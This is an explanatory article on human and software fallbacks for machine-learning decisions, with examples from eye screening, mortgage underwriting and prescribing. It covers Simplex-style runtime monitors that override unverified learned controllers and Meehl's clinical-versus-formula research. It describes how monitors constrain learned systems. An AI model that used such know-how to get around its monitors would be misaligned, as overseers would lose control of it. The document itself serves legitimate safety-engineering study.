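# Rule-based human review as a fallback for machine-learning decisions

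## The model, the trigger and the procedure

In rule-based human review, a machine-learning model decides the ordinary cases, and people following written instructions decide the cases that the model cannot handle or that its owners do not trust it with. Versions of this arrangement are used in medical screening, mortgage lending and drug prescribing, and driverless cars use a related one in which software follows the instructions. Its value depends on whether people following the instructions do better than the model on the cases they receive, and researchers disagree about how often they do.

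### An eye scan in Scotland

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye, long before the patient notices anything. Scotland therefore invites people with diabetes aged 12 and over to regular screening, where staff photograph both eyes. A program called iGradingM reads the photographs first. It uses a support vector machine, a method that learns a boundary between two classes from labelled examples. *Deep learning detection of diabetic retinopathy in Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme* (Fleming, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes how the program sorts each visit into one of two groups: those with readable photographs that show no disease, and those with photographs that a person must grade.

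*Automated grading for diabetic retinopathy* (Fleming, Goatman and colleagues, 2010) reports an audit of the Scottish software on 33,535 patients from Glasgow and Fife and describes the software's steps. The program locates the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the fovea, the centre of sharp vision, to check that the camera pointed at the right area. It then checks whether enough small vessels are visible around the fovea. It searches for the tiny bulges and dots of blood that mark early disease only if both eyes pass. If one photograph is cloudy, it fails the vessel check, and the program skips the search and sends the visit to a person.

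That person works from a grading scheme. The current version, *Diabetic Eye Screening Grading Scheme Guidance* (Gavin, 2025), sets measurable tests of an adequate image: the whole optic disc must be visible with a rim of retina around it, the fovea must lie at least two disc diameters from the edge, and the fine "third generation" vessels around the fovea must be visible. A photograph that fails is graded R6, which requires an alternative examination within the screening programme. The only exception is that a program called Optomize overrules the R6 if the visible part of the retina already shows disease serious enough for a hospital referral.

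A first grader who confirms that a photograph is unreadable passes it to a second-level grader, according to *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), a review for the UK National Screening Committee, which advises British ministers on screening. Zachariah, Wykes and Yorston (2015), in *The Scottish Diabetic Retinopathy Screening programme*, describe these graders as specially trained optometrists and nurses. The patient then gets a new appointment, so no one has to guess the state of the eye.

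### The parts and their names

The eye scan passed through a learned model, a trigger and a fixed procedure. A *learned model* is a program whose decision rule was fitted to data rather than written by hand. The Scottish software only partly fits this definition, because its designers wrote the image filters by hand and trained only the last stage, which separates real lesions from lookalikes, on 35 images with 198 marked lesions. A *trigger* is the test that decides whether a case leaves the model. A *fixed procedure* is a set of steps that people wrote in advance and that prescribes the same action whenever the same conditions hold. *Fallback* is a broader term for whatever decides a case when the model is not allowed to, whether or not its steps were written down.

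*Handing over* means sending a case from the model to the fallback. Research papers call it rejection, abstention or deferral. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of the field by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), represents the combined system as a function m. For a case x, m(x) = h(x) if the trigger accepts the model's prediction h(x), and m(x) = ∅ if it does not. The formula does not cover the fallback, which takes over the patient's case when m(x) = ∅.

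Scotland's trigger is wider than this formula suggests. People review the photographs that the software cannot read and every photograph in which it finds signs of disease. The only result the software can issue without human review is "no disease".

*Coverage* is the share of cases that the model decides alone. In the audit it was 36.3 percent, or 12,185 of 33,535 patients. An earlier study of 6,722 patients in the Grampian region had found 45.7 percent. Fleming and colleagues suspected that the cameras caused the difference, because eight of the ten in the audit produced artefacts, and dirt or a faulty sensor can leave dots that look like lesions. So coverage depends on the equipment and the patients as well as on the model. The deep-learning replacement that Fleming and colleagues tested in 2024 would have sent 43.84 percent of visits to people, so its coverage on their data was about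 56 percent.

Cases can be hard for a model in two different ways. An *ambiguous case* is of a familiar kind, but the evidence supports more than one answer. In the audit, for example, seven senior ophthalmologists regraded 127 patients whom the human graders had flagged and the software had passed. None of these patients had set off the trigger. All seven ophthalmologists gave the same grade in only 20 cases, and in 27 they split four to three over whether the patient needed anything beyond routine recall. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that more data of the same sort may not help with such cases, because the recorded features may not settle the answer. (They also count a case as ambiguous if a model gets it wrong because the model's form is too simple.)

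An *unfamiliar case* is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's stated confidence means little. Broken sensors, gradual changes in the population and deliberate attempts to fool the model can all produce such cases. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) describes a model for predicting which IBM employees would resign. One employee in Australia had gone 17 years without a promotion, and the data contained nobody similar. Many classifiers use distance from the boundary between two classes as their measure of confidence, and that distance is close to meaningless where there were no examples to fix the boundary. The paper recommends that a person always examine a rare combination of features, however confident the model appears.

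The cloudy photograph is closer to the unfamiliar kind. A lesion detector's output on it would be unreliable. The designers knew this, so they put a quality check before the detector instead of relying on the detector's confidence. Such a check works for kinds of failure that someone has foreseen.

### Three jobs called human review

The Scottish grader follows written steps to decide the case afresh. Four or more blot haemorrhages (larger spots of blood) in one half of the retina mean another photograph in six months, and that many in each half mean referral to a hospital specialist. Two graders who count the same spots should reach the same outcome.

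A mortgage lender who assesses a loan by hand also decides afresh, but with *discretion*, the freedom to depart from a rule or a recommendation. Fannie Mae, an American company that buys home loans from lenders, runs an automated system called Desktop Underwriter. Fannie Mae's *B3-2-07, Refer with Caution Recommendations* (2023) explains that the system marks an application "Refer with Caution" when the risk is more than the company accepts for loans on the automated route. Lenders may instead choose manual assessment. Fannie Mae's *B3-1-01, Comprehensive Risk Assessment* (2025) supplies a written eligibility matrix as a foundation for this, but the lender must also judge how several risk factors add up in one application. Fannie Mae sends lenders who want a "more precise or definitive" recommendation back to the automated system, and does not present the lender's judgement as the better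 method.

In the third job, the reviewer receives the model's answer and approves or rejects it. Rejecting the answer and replacing it with a human decision is called an *override*. Utah is running a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes two safeguards, a physician's check of the AI's early output and the automatic referral of complex cases to clinicians. IT Brief UK reported that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, and that later renewals in that class would go ahead without their review. The pilot therefore includes two different jobs, working out what to do in a complex case and noticing if something is wrong with a proposed renewal.

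The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) keeps the two processes in separate parts of the safety protocol and requires monthly figures on how often the AI and a physician agree. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing whether the physician saw the AI's answer before deciding. High agreement is good evidence for both decisions if they were made independently, but otherwise it could also mean that the physician deferred to the AI.

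For this reason evidence about one job need not hold for another. Evidence that graders count haemorrhages consistently does not show that loan officers weigh risks well, and neither finding would show that a doctor would catch a bad renewal. This problem has arisen in the English eye-screening programme, which uses human graders throughout. A proposal would replace the first grader with software. The UK National Screening Committee's review found many studies that compared software with human graders, but none that compared the final grades from the all-human pathway with those from the proposed one, in which human second and third graders would follow the software. Nobody knows how second graders would behave if the software sent them many more healthy eyes. The review recommended a trial inside the working service.

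Real procedures often combine fixed rules with judgement. Scotland's scheme leaves the recall interval for one grade "discretionary", and its cover note includes a request that clinicians judge whether the guideline fits the patient. In England, the NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme gives graders measurable tests for an inadequate image, but a senior grader then chooses among five outcomes, from a repeat photograph to exclusion from screening. One therefore has to assess how much the written rules determine at each step, rather than for the procedure as a whole.

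### Procedures without people, and the time available

Software can also carry out a fixed procedure, as Optomize does when it overrules an R6. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe mechanisms in driverless cars that detect a failure or an uncertain prediction, stop the autonomous control software, and switch to a backup system or return control to the driver. Microsoft's design guidance allows a system to fall back to a human or to other software, such as an older technology or a simpler version of the same model. A simpler learned model is not a fixed procedure, though, because nobody wrote its decision rule.

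The time available largely determines which of these is possible. Healthcare Improvement Scotland's *Diabetic eye screening* (2026) requires screening services to issue results within 20 working days, which leaves enough time for three graders in turn. A mortgage application can also wait for a person to review the credit report and income documents. A car's control system may have only milliseconds. Varshney and Alemzadeh accept manual examination only where there is enough time. For millisecond decisions, they leave only devices like the dead man's switch on a train, which halts the machine when the driver lets go. Halting is also a fixed procedure, and it is a good one only where standing still is safe.

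Handing control back to a driver falls between these extremes, because a person is present but may have no time to review anything. Microsoft's list of common pitfalls includes signals that come too late or go unnoticed, and users who do not know how to take over or what to do once they have.

A long deadline does not guarantee a careful review. A patient may wait up to twenty working days, but a grader with a full queue will spend very little of that time on any one photograph. *Review capacity*, the number of handed-over cases that reviewers can handle properly in a given time, is a separate limit from the deadline.

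### Missed harm and false alarms

A system of this kind can pass a case that needed attention (a missed harm) or flag one that did not (a false alarm). In the Scottish audit, the software wrongly passed 37 patients and flagged 17,346 who needed only routine recall, or about 470 unneeded flags for every missed patient. Of these 17,346 patients, 6,678 did have mild disease, so flagging them was correct in a narrower sense: the software is meant to detect mild disease, even though it requires only the next routine photograph.

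A grader can correct a false alarm, though this takes some working time, but a missed harm never reaches the fallback, so no review procedure can correct it. The English programme guards against the same problem among its human graders by sending a random 10 percent of apparently normal images to a second grader, and the proposal for automated grading would keep that sample.

Products differ in which error they tend to make. The UK National Screening Committee's *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that most automated graders match humans at finding more severe eye disease, but most do worse at recognising healthy eyes. In May 2026 the committee still did not recommend adding them to the screening programme. How many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed harm depends on how serious each is. Once someone has put numbers on that, a mathematical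 rule can set the trigger.

The software's miss rate depends on which patients are counted. The 37 missed patients were 0.11 percent of everyone screened, but 0.9 percent of the 4,041 who needed more than routine recall. Of the 1,130 patients with referable maculopathy, signs of damage near the centre of vision that call for a specialist, the software missed 31, or 2.7 percent. Fleming and colleagues thought it probably missed these patients because their eyes had fatty deposits but no obvious microaneurysms for it to find. It missed nobody in the three more serious grades of retinopathy outside that central area. The true miss rates may be higher, since the audit did not look for disease that the human graders had also missed.

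Standard training methods have the same weakness. Designers usually choose the decision rule h that gives the smallest average loss over n training examples, (1/n) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ), where L measures how far the prediction h(xᵢ) is from the true answer yᵢ. An error that occurs once in ten thousand cases adds one ten-thousandth of its size to that average, so it barely affects the choice of h unless L is very large for that error. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that L typically measures distance from the right answer, not injury to a person. Situations absent from the training data add nothing to the average. They cite a car on autopilot that failed to brake for a tall white truck under a bright sky, the first known death in over 130 million miles, before which the average would have looked excellent.

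### Four views

Safety engineers hold that a simple procedure that people can check in advance should take over when a learned model's behaviour is unknown and the harm could be severe. Statisticians who distrust human overrides reply that people make decisions worse on average when they depart from a model's recommendation, even if each departure seems sensible at the time. Researchers who train systems to choose between model and human think that neither should be preferred in general, and that the choice for each kind of case should depend on which errs less in the data. Critics of human review argue that it often makes a system look safe even though reviewers overlook the model's mistakes.

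## The engineering case for a simple procedure that can be checked

### Known and unknown odds

Safety engineers distinguish dangers whose probabilities they know from dangers whose probabilities they don't. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, used this distinction to make sense of 24 principles from the engineering literature, and Varshney and Alemzadeh based their definition of safety in machine learning on it. Under their definition, an unwanted outcome is a harm only if its cost exceeds some threshold of severity. *Risk* is the expected cost when the probabilities of the outcomes are known. *Epistemic uncertainty* is the lack of some or all of that knowledge when more information could in principle supply it. Making a system safer means reducing both risk and epistemic uncertainty.

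Some decision theorists reject the distinction, arguing that one can always express ignorance as a probability. The reference article *Safety Engineering* gives a practical reason for keeping it. Even a good estimate of how often a part fails may be wrong, and many safety measures exist to limit damage from causes of failure that nobody has identified.

Minimising average loss in training deals only with risk. The training examples may come from a different population than the cases the model will meet, and where there are no examples the decision rule depends entirely on the kind of function the designers chose to fit. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, argues that when a clinic uses a model on only a handful of patients, the maximum error matters more than the average. He separates high-stakes uses, such as diagnosis, lending and sentencing, from low-stakes ones,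 such as choosing which news story a web portal shows first. The portal can test its model on billions of clicks and a mistake does little harm, so minimising the average is enough. He thinks high-stakes uses usually involve fewer predictions and more uncertainty, though some involve many predictions. The Scottish eye-screening audit, for example, covered 33,535 patients.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a consensus report from a body that advises the US government on science, compares learned models with engineering standards. The best image classifier it cites labelled 97.0 percent of a standard test set correctly. A common requirement for a safety-critical system is an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The classifier's error rate is more than ten million times higher. The comparison is loose, because the classifier's errors are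 counted per photograph, while aviation engineers count failures per hour of flight, and most misread photographs would harm nobody.

The National Academies trace part of this gap to training, which lowers the overall error rate by trading worse performance on rare cases for better performance on common ones. A medical model from a university hospital may therefore do badly at a hospital for veterans, where conditions that were rare in the training data are common. Engineers also cannot simply prove that a large model is safe. According to the National Academies, methods for proving properties of neural networks were "orders of magnitude behind" the best image models at the end of 2024. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still calls full verification of general-purpose models "technically remote". Engineers who want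 to use such models must build a safe system from parts that are not safe enough on their own.

Varshney and Alemzadeh apply Möller and Hansson's four groups of safety principles to machine learning. Inherently safe design removes the hazard, for example by keeping hydrogen out of an airship. Safety reserves make a structure stronger than its expected load requires. *Safe fail* means that a system remains safe when it stops doing its job, like a boiler whose valve releases the pressure. Procedural safeguards include audits, training and posted warnings. A model that hands a case to a person instead of predicting avoids a wrong prediction. Varshney and Alemzadeh class this as safe fail, which is why they want a person to examine every rare combination of features.

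The comparison with a boiler valve is incomplete, because opening the valve relieves the pressure, but a patient whom the software declines to classify still needs a diagnosis. The safety of the arrangement therefore depends on what the reviewer does next.

### A slow program behind a fast one

In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described a way of using components that nobody can verify, which he called "using simplicity to control complexity". In a later position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with two programs that sort a list. Programmers have proved that BubbleSort, which is slow, always sorts correctly. ComplexFastSort is fast but too complicated to prove correct.

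The system runs the fast program first and keeps it and BubbleSort in separate virtual machines. The fast program can access the list only through a small verified object that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. When the program finishes, the object goes through the list once to check that it is in order. If the program delivers a sorted list before a timer runs out, the system uses that list. Otherwise, BubbleSort sorts the items. The output is always correct, and the longest possible wait is the time on the timer plus the time for the check and for BubbleSort.

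A lecture at the University of Illinois illustrates the same idea with a student's problem. Joe remembers bubble sort but has only a 50 percent chance of writing the faster quick sort correctly. A correct and fast program earns an A, a correct and slow one a B, and an incorrect one an F. If he hands in quick sort alone, he has equal chances of an A and an F. If his program checks quick sort's output and falls back on bubble sort when the check fails, he has equal chances of an A and a B.

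This approach depends on being able to check the result. Anyone can confirm that a list is in order without knowing how the program sorted it, and checking is much easier than sorting. Few of the decisions that people leave to learned models have such a test. Nobody can confirm a diagnosis by reading down a list, and Sha concedes that in controlling a vehicle or machine it may be impossible to tell whether a command is correct. He proposes checking instead whether the system could still recover after carrying out the command.

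### Simplex

The *Simplex architecture* applies this to machines. It has an advanced controller that nobody has verified, a simple baseline controller that engineers have proved safe, and a decision module that switches between them. When the advanced controller proposes a command, the decision module computes the state it would lead to. If the baseline controller could recover from that state, the command goes through, even if it is a poor one. If not, the decision module rejects the command and gives control to the baseline controller.

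In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) write each safety requirement as a function φᵢ of the system's state x, with φᵢ(x) ≥ 0 when the state meets the requirement. The constraint set C_A contains every state that meets all the requirements. The safe set C_S is a smaller set inside C_A. Under a given controller, a system that starts in C_S stays there. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in C_A because it has not yet hit anything, but it is outside C_S because no brakes could stop it in time. If its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second, the car needs v²/2a = 44.7²/16, or about 125 metres, to stop, so the decision module must switch at least that far from the wall.

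With weaker brakes, it would have to switch earlier. In general, a less capable backup leaves the advanced controller less freedom. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) try to reduce this restriction for mobile robots. They provide several verified controllers and calculate during operation where each could recover, so that the unverified controller can use more of the space.

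Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, whose normal controller is complex and performs well over a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing first developed for the 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years when Sha wrote. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of states that the secondary controller can stabilise. Sha calls the older laws simple because they have little "residual complexity", his term for the number of states that still need checking. A formal proof reduces that number to zero, but Sha also accepts long, well-understood use as a way to reduce it. A written human procedure could conceivably meet this looser standard.

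A human operator can also need a backup. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and the pilot did not respond to his instructor's radio calls. A collision-avoidance system, which the US Air Force had introduced less than two years earlier, then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The software follows a fixed procedure, taking the same two steps whatever the reason for the dive.

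Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify in any such design:

- *Protection*: faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part or the software that switches between them.
- *Timeliness*: the simple part acts within its time limits.
- *Fault tolerance*: the simple part works correctly despite every fault that the engineers have allowed for.

Protection, timeliness and fault tolerance each have a counterpart in human review. For the Scottish eye scan, protection would mean that the software's result does not sway the grader, and timeliness would mean that the grader gets to the photograph before the deadline. Fault tolerance would mean that the grading scheme gives a sound answer for any photograph the software could not handle.

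### Checking the backup while it runs

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that engineers have no direct method for proving a backup safe in advance when the system's dynamics or limits are nonlinear. Their design replaces the proof with a check at every step of operation.

The advanced controller proposes a command, and the baseline controller extends it into a plan that ends somewhere the system can safely remain. For a car, this could be a stop at the side of the road. The decision module simulates the plan or, if wind and other disturbances matter, calculates every state the plan could lead to. If the plan passes this check, the system stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan fails or the check takes too long, the system continues with the plan it stored earlier.

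The proof of safety is a short induction. The system starts with one safe plan in storage, and the decision module replaces it only with another safe plan, so a safe plan is always available. Neither controller has to be right, and the baseline controller "can even be incorrect" and may itself be a neural network. In one test, 15 simulated F-16s flew across a circle. Two aircraft collided when the neural networks flew them alone, but with the checks all 15 crossed and stayed 1,500 feet apart. A decision module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy the proof, but the aircraft would never reach their destinations. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that if every command from the advanced controller leaves a way to recover, and the other two components work optimally, the advanced controller keeps full control.

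*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) extends such checks to learned certificates, which are functions meant to show that a controller is safe, and verifies these functions a short way ahead during operation. *GURU* (2026) uses Simplex for teams of AI agents in engineering work. The agents propose actions, validated solvers and collision-avoidance algorithms form the verified layer, and a rules engine decides between the two. Zheng and colleagues describe the principle as separating capability from authority, meaning that the learned model may propose anything, but its power to act depends on the monitor.

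This approach is also practical for models that change often. Hobbs and colleagues explain that engineers can replace the main controller without repeating the safety proof, because the proof doesn't depend on that controller. They add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, which run-time checks should supplement but cannot replace.

These designs still require trust in the decision module and in its information about its surroundings. Zheng and colleagues warn that if a perception system misses a pedestrian, the car can make the wrong decision even when its reasoning is formally correct. A second copy of the same learned component may make the same mistake, which is why *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) favours backups with different algorithms or sensors. The checks also need a model that predicts what an action will do. Physics provides one for cars and aircraft,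 but nobody has an equally good one for loans or medical treatment, so the engineers' case for those decisions has to rest on error rates.

### What the fallback gains in the worst case

Suppose a model errs on 1 percent of familiar cases, a written procedure errs on 5 percent of all cases, and 2 percent of cases are unfamiliar. Nobody knows how often the model errs on the unfamiliar ones. Out of 100,000 cases, 98,000 are familiar, and the model gets 980 of them wrong. It may get anywhere from none to all of the other 2,000 wrong, so its overall error rate is between 0.98 and 2.98 percent.

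A perfect trigger would send exactly those 2,000 cases to the procedure. The procedure would get 100 of them wrong, bringing the total to 1,080 errors, or 1.08 percent. The procedure alone would make 5,000 errors.

| Arrangement | Model errs on 0% of unfamiliar cases | Model errs on 5% | Model errs on 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.98% | 1.08% | 2.98% |
| Model with perfect trigger and procedure | 1.08% | 1.08% | 1.08% |
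| Procedure alone | 5% | 5% | 5% |

So the procedure is much less accurate than the model overall but may still be the better choice for one case in fifty. If u is the share of unfamiliar cases, e the model's error rate on them and p the procedure's, the fallback reduces the overall error rate by u(e − p). When e is below p, which is 5 percent here, the fallback adds errors. For example, if e is 2 percent, the model alone would make 1,020 errors and the fallback would add 60.

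The formula does not include the model's error rate on familiar cases, so improving the model on those cases does not make the fallback less useful. *Safe Design* draws a similar lesson from the Titanic, whose watertight compartments did not justify carrying fewer lifeboats.

An engineer would choose the fallback here because it limits the worst result. If the model turns out to be perfect on unfamiliar cases, using the fallback loses 0.10 percentage points. If the model gets them all wrong, going without the fallback loses 1.90. Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend methods that keep the largest such loss small. They write this largest loss as max_θ (R(h, θ) − R*(θ)), where θ stands for the unknown conditions, R(h, θ) for the expected loss of the chosen rule h, and R*(θ) for the lowest expected loss available to someone who knew θ.

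A decision theorist who prefers probabilities would ask only whether the average of their estimates for e exceeds 5 percent. Someone who thought every value equally likely would expect the model to err on half the unfamiliar cases and 1.98 percent of all cases, so they would also choose the fallback. The two approaches lead to different choices when there is good but incomplete evidence that the model performs well on unfamiliar cases.

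The amount of evidence that can be gathered therefore matters. In the lecture slides *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, Dietterich (2025) notes that learning theory gives guarantees only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. If a system in use mostly meets cases that the data covered poorly, its error can be arbitrarily large. The top of the range is therefore possible, but not necessarily likely, since a model trained on very varied data may handle many new kinds of case well. Engineers can test this by withholding some kinds of case from training, but the National Academies point out that nobody can check before deployment whether the withheld kinds resemble those that appear later.

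The procedure's 5 percent error rate is just as doubtful. The example assumes that the procedure works as well on unfamiliar cases as on others, but the people who wrote it also had known cases in mind. If it errs on 20 percent of the unfamiliar cases, the combination errs on 1.38 percent of all cases, and the model is the better choice for unfamiliar cases if its error rate on them is below 20 percent. A real trigger would also miss some unfamiliar cases.

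### A person is not verified software

The main objection to using this argument for human review comes from the engineers' own work. Sha gives human operators as an example of "complex and unverifiable components", alongside highly complex software. In one of his cases, a patient after surgery can press a button for more morphine, and the pump must be safe whatever the patient does. In the F-16, the pilot was the part that failed, and the fixed procedure ran in software. The National Academies warn that a human controller may lose track of the situation, miss signs of danger and act wrongly. A design that puts a person in the baseline controller's place seems to reverse Simplex. Even perfect written steps do not guarantee that a tired reviewer will follow them.

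Engineers have several answers, though none restores the proof. One is that a safe system can still carry some risk. The National Academies define a system as safe when its risk is below a level that society tolerates, and they include "predictable human interaction" among the elements of a safe design. On this view reviewers can make mistakes, but someone must know roughly how often they do. The worked example needed only an error rate for the procedure. Written steps help to establish one, because a second person can repeat them on the same case and compare the result. A reviewer who decides by unrecorded judgement is much harder to audit.

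Another answer is to have software check the person's work. Sha notes that his sorting system remains correct if a human does the sorting, because the verified object checks the list and BubbleSort sorts it if the check fails. This works wherever a simple test can catch a bad answer, such as a dose above a legal maximum, but it does not help with a plausible misdiagnosis.

Engineers can also give the first, urgent step to software and leave the person with a decision that can wait. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a group of fast aircraft could fly in non-intersecting circles "to allow time for human intervention". Dietterich calls such a fallback state a "minimum risk condition" and says in his slides that designers should identify it in advance. In a webinar on the National Academies report, covered by Lab Manager, he asked for processes "both automated and human" to deal with novel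 situations. Scotland's re-examination of patients with unreadable photographs is somewhat similar, but the delay is safe only if the patient's eyes do not get worse in the meantime.

The reply is convincing if someone has measured the reviewers' error rate on the cases the model hands over. A rate measured on ordinary cases is weaker evidence, since the handed-over cases may be harder for people too. If nobody has measured either rate, the fallback replaces the model's unknown error rate on unfamiliar cases with the reviewer's, which is also unknown.

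## The statistical case against letting people overrule a model

Since the mid-twentieth century, psychologists have compared experts' predictions with those of formulas by giving both the same facts and checking which is right more often. The formula usually does at least as well. Statisticians who distrust human overrides begin their argument with this result.

### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. Grove and Meehl define them in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996). In the clinical method, a person weighs the facts informally, sometimes after talking to colleagues. In the mechanical method, an explicit procedure, such as an equation, determines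 the prediction. "Clinical" refers only to how someone combines the facts, so a bank officer who informally judges a company's accounts also uses the clinical method.

The studies that Meehl reviewed favoured the formulas. Twenty-five years later, Dawes wrote in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that he could find no study in which clinical judgement had outperformed the formula when both used the same recorded facts.

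*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. On average, mechanical predictions were about 10 percent more accurate than experts' predictions, and they were substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis. The formula had no substantial advantage in more than half of the studies, so the case against experts is that they seldom beat it, even though they cost far more to consult.

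### A formula with equal weights

Dawes wanted to know how good the formula has to be. He worked with linear models, which multiply each fact by a weight and add up the results. Statisticians normally use regression to find the weights that best fit past cases, but Dawes gave every fact the same weight.

One of his examples compares two applicants to graduate school. One has 750 on the entrance test and a grade average of 3.3, and the other has 680 and 3.7. The numbers are on different scales, so they need converting before anyone can add them. Suppose applicants average 650 on the test with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 75, and average 3.5 in their grades with a standard deviation of 0.25. The equal-weight score is then

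S = (test − 650)/75 + (grades − 3.5)/0.25

The applicant with the better test result scores 1.33 − 0.80 = 0.53, and the applicant with the better grades scores 0.40 + 0.80 = 1.20. The formula ranks the second applicant higher every time. A professor who believes in the same rule may still mark that applicant down by 0.7 on a bad day, which is enough to reverse the order.

The cost of such lapses is easy to calculate. Write the professor's judgement as J = S + e, where e is a random variation unrelated to how the student turns out. If r is the correlation between S and the student's later success, the correlation between J and success is

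r × √(Var(S) / (Var(S) + Var(e)))

If r is 0.48 and e varies as much as S does, the professor's correlation is 0.48 × 0.71, or 0.34. Removing e raises it to 0.48. The professor's information and weights haven't changed, so the whole improvement comes from consistency.

At the University of Oregon, Dawes used test scores, grades and the selectivity of each student's college to predict how the faculty would later rate 111 psychology students. Weighting these measures equally gave predictions that correlated 0.48 with the faculty's ratings. Regression weights gave 0.38 on students Dawes had not used to fit them. The admissions committee's own ratings correlated only 0.19 with the later ones, though that figure covers just 23 of the students.

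Psychologists have also tested consistency more directly, by fitting a formula to an expert's past judgements and then letting the formula replace the expert. The formula copies the expert's habits and leaves out the day-to-day variation. Dawes lists five studies that did this, with these average correlations between prediction and outcome:

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formula copying each judge | Equal weights | Regression on new cases |
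|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.97 | not given |

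The copies beat the judges in every row. Dawes then replaced the judges' weights with random ones, keeping only the direction of each fact (better grades still counted in an applicant's favour), and these formulas did about as well as the copies. So the judges' sense of how much each fact matters added little. This happens because different weightings tend to produce similar rankings. For two unrelated facts x and y, for instance, the scores x + 2y and 2x + y correlate at 0.80.

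Dawes knew of one published exception. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. They classified 74 percent of the firms correctly, against 72 percent for the formulas that copied them. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80 percent correctly. When Lewis Goldberg rescaled some lopsided financial ratios and reanalysed the data, most of the formulas beat the loan officers they copied, so a formula's success can depend on how someone prepares its data.

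### Fixed rules, whoever applies them

In another study that Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They recorded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity. The overall rating did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features did. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing and recording the relevant facts but poor at combining them. He and Bernard Corrigan had written earlier that the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to ...".

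The Scottish grader counts blot haemorrhages and applies a written scheme to determine what happens next. By Grove and Meehl's definition, this is a mechanical method, even though a person carries it out. The mortgage lender who judges how several risk factors add up is using the clinical method.

The research from Meehl to Grove supports fixed rules over discretion. Because a learned model is also a mechanical rule, this research gives no support for preferring people to models. It also does not show that learned models are better than written procedures, since most of the studies did not compare the two. A safety engineer can cite it to support giving reviewers a strict procedure, but not as evidence that the procedure will outperform the model.

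Dawes's table does include a small comparison of a crude rule with a fitted one. Equal weights did better where there were 90 or 111 students to learn from, and regression did better where there were 861 patients. Dawes estimated that regression starts to do better at roughly 15 to 20 past cases for each fact in the formula. This suggests that a simple written rule is most likely to beat a learned model on kinds of case that were scarce in the training data. But whoever writes the rule still has to know which facts matter in those cases and in which direction.

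### The broken leg

Meehl thought people should sometimes overrule the formula. He imagined a sociologist whose equation gives a 90 percent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and who then learns that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would drop the prediction. The equation has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that none occurred in the sociologist's data, but everyone knows that a person with a broken leg tends to stay at home.

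The broken leg makes this an unfamiliar case, like the IBM employee who had gone 17 years without a promotion. Statisticians and safety engineers agree that the formula deserves little trust here, but they disagree about whether the person handling the case should get to decide that it is an exception.

A reviewer who catches most of a formula's real exceptions can still increase the total number of errors. Suppose a formula answers yes or no and is right in 80 percent of ordinary cases. Among 10,000 cases, 100 are real broken legs, exceptions on which the formula is always wrong. A reviewer spots 90 of them and corrects the answers, but also imagines a broken leg in 5 percent of the 9,900 ordinary cases, which is 495. Reversing those answers spoils 396 that were right and corrects 99 that were wrong. Overall, the reviewer adds 207 errors. To reduce errors, the reviewer would have to imagine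 a broken leg in fewer than about 1.5 percent of ordinary cases.

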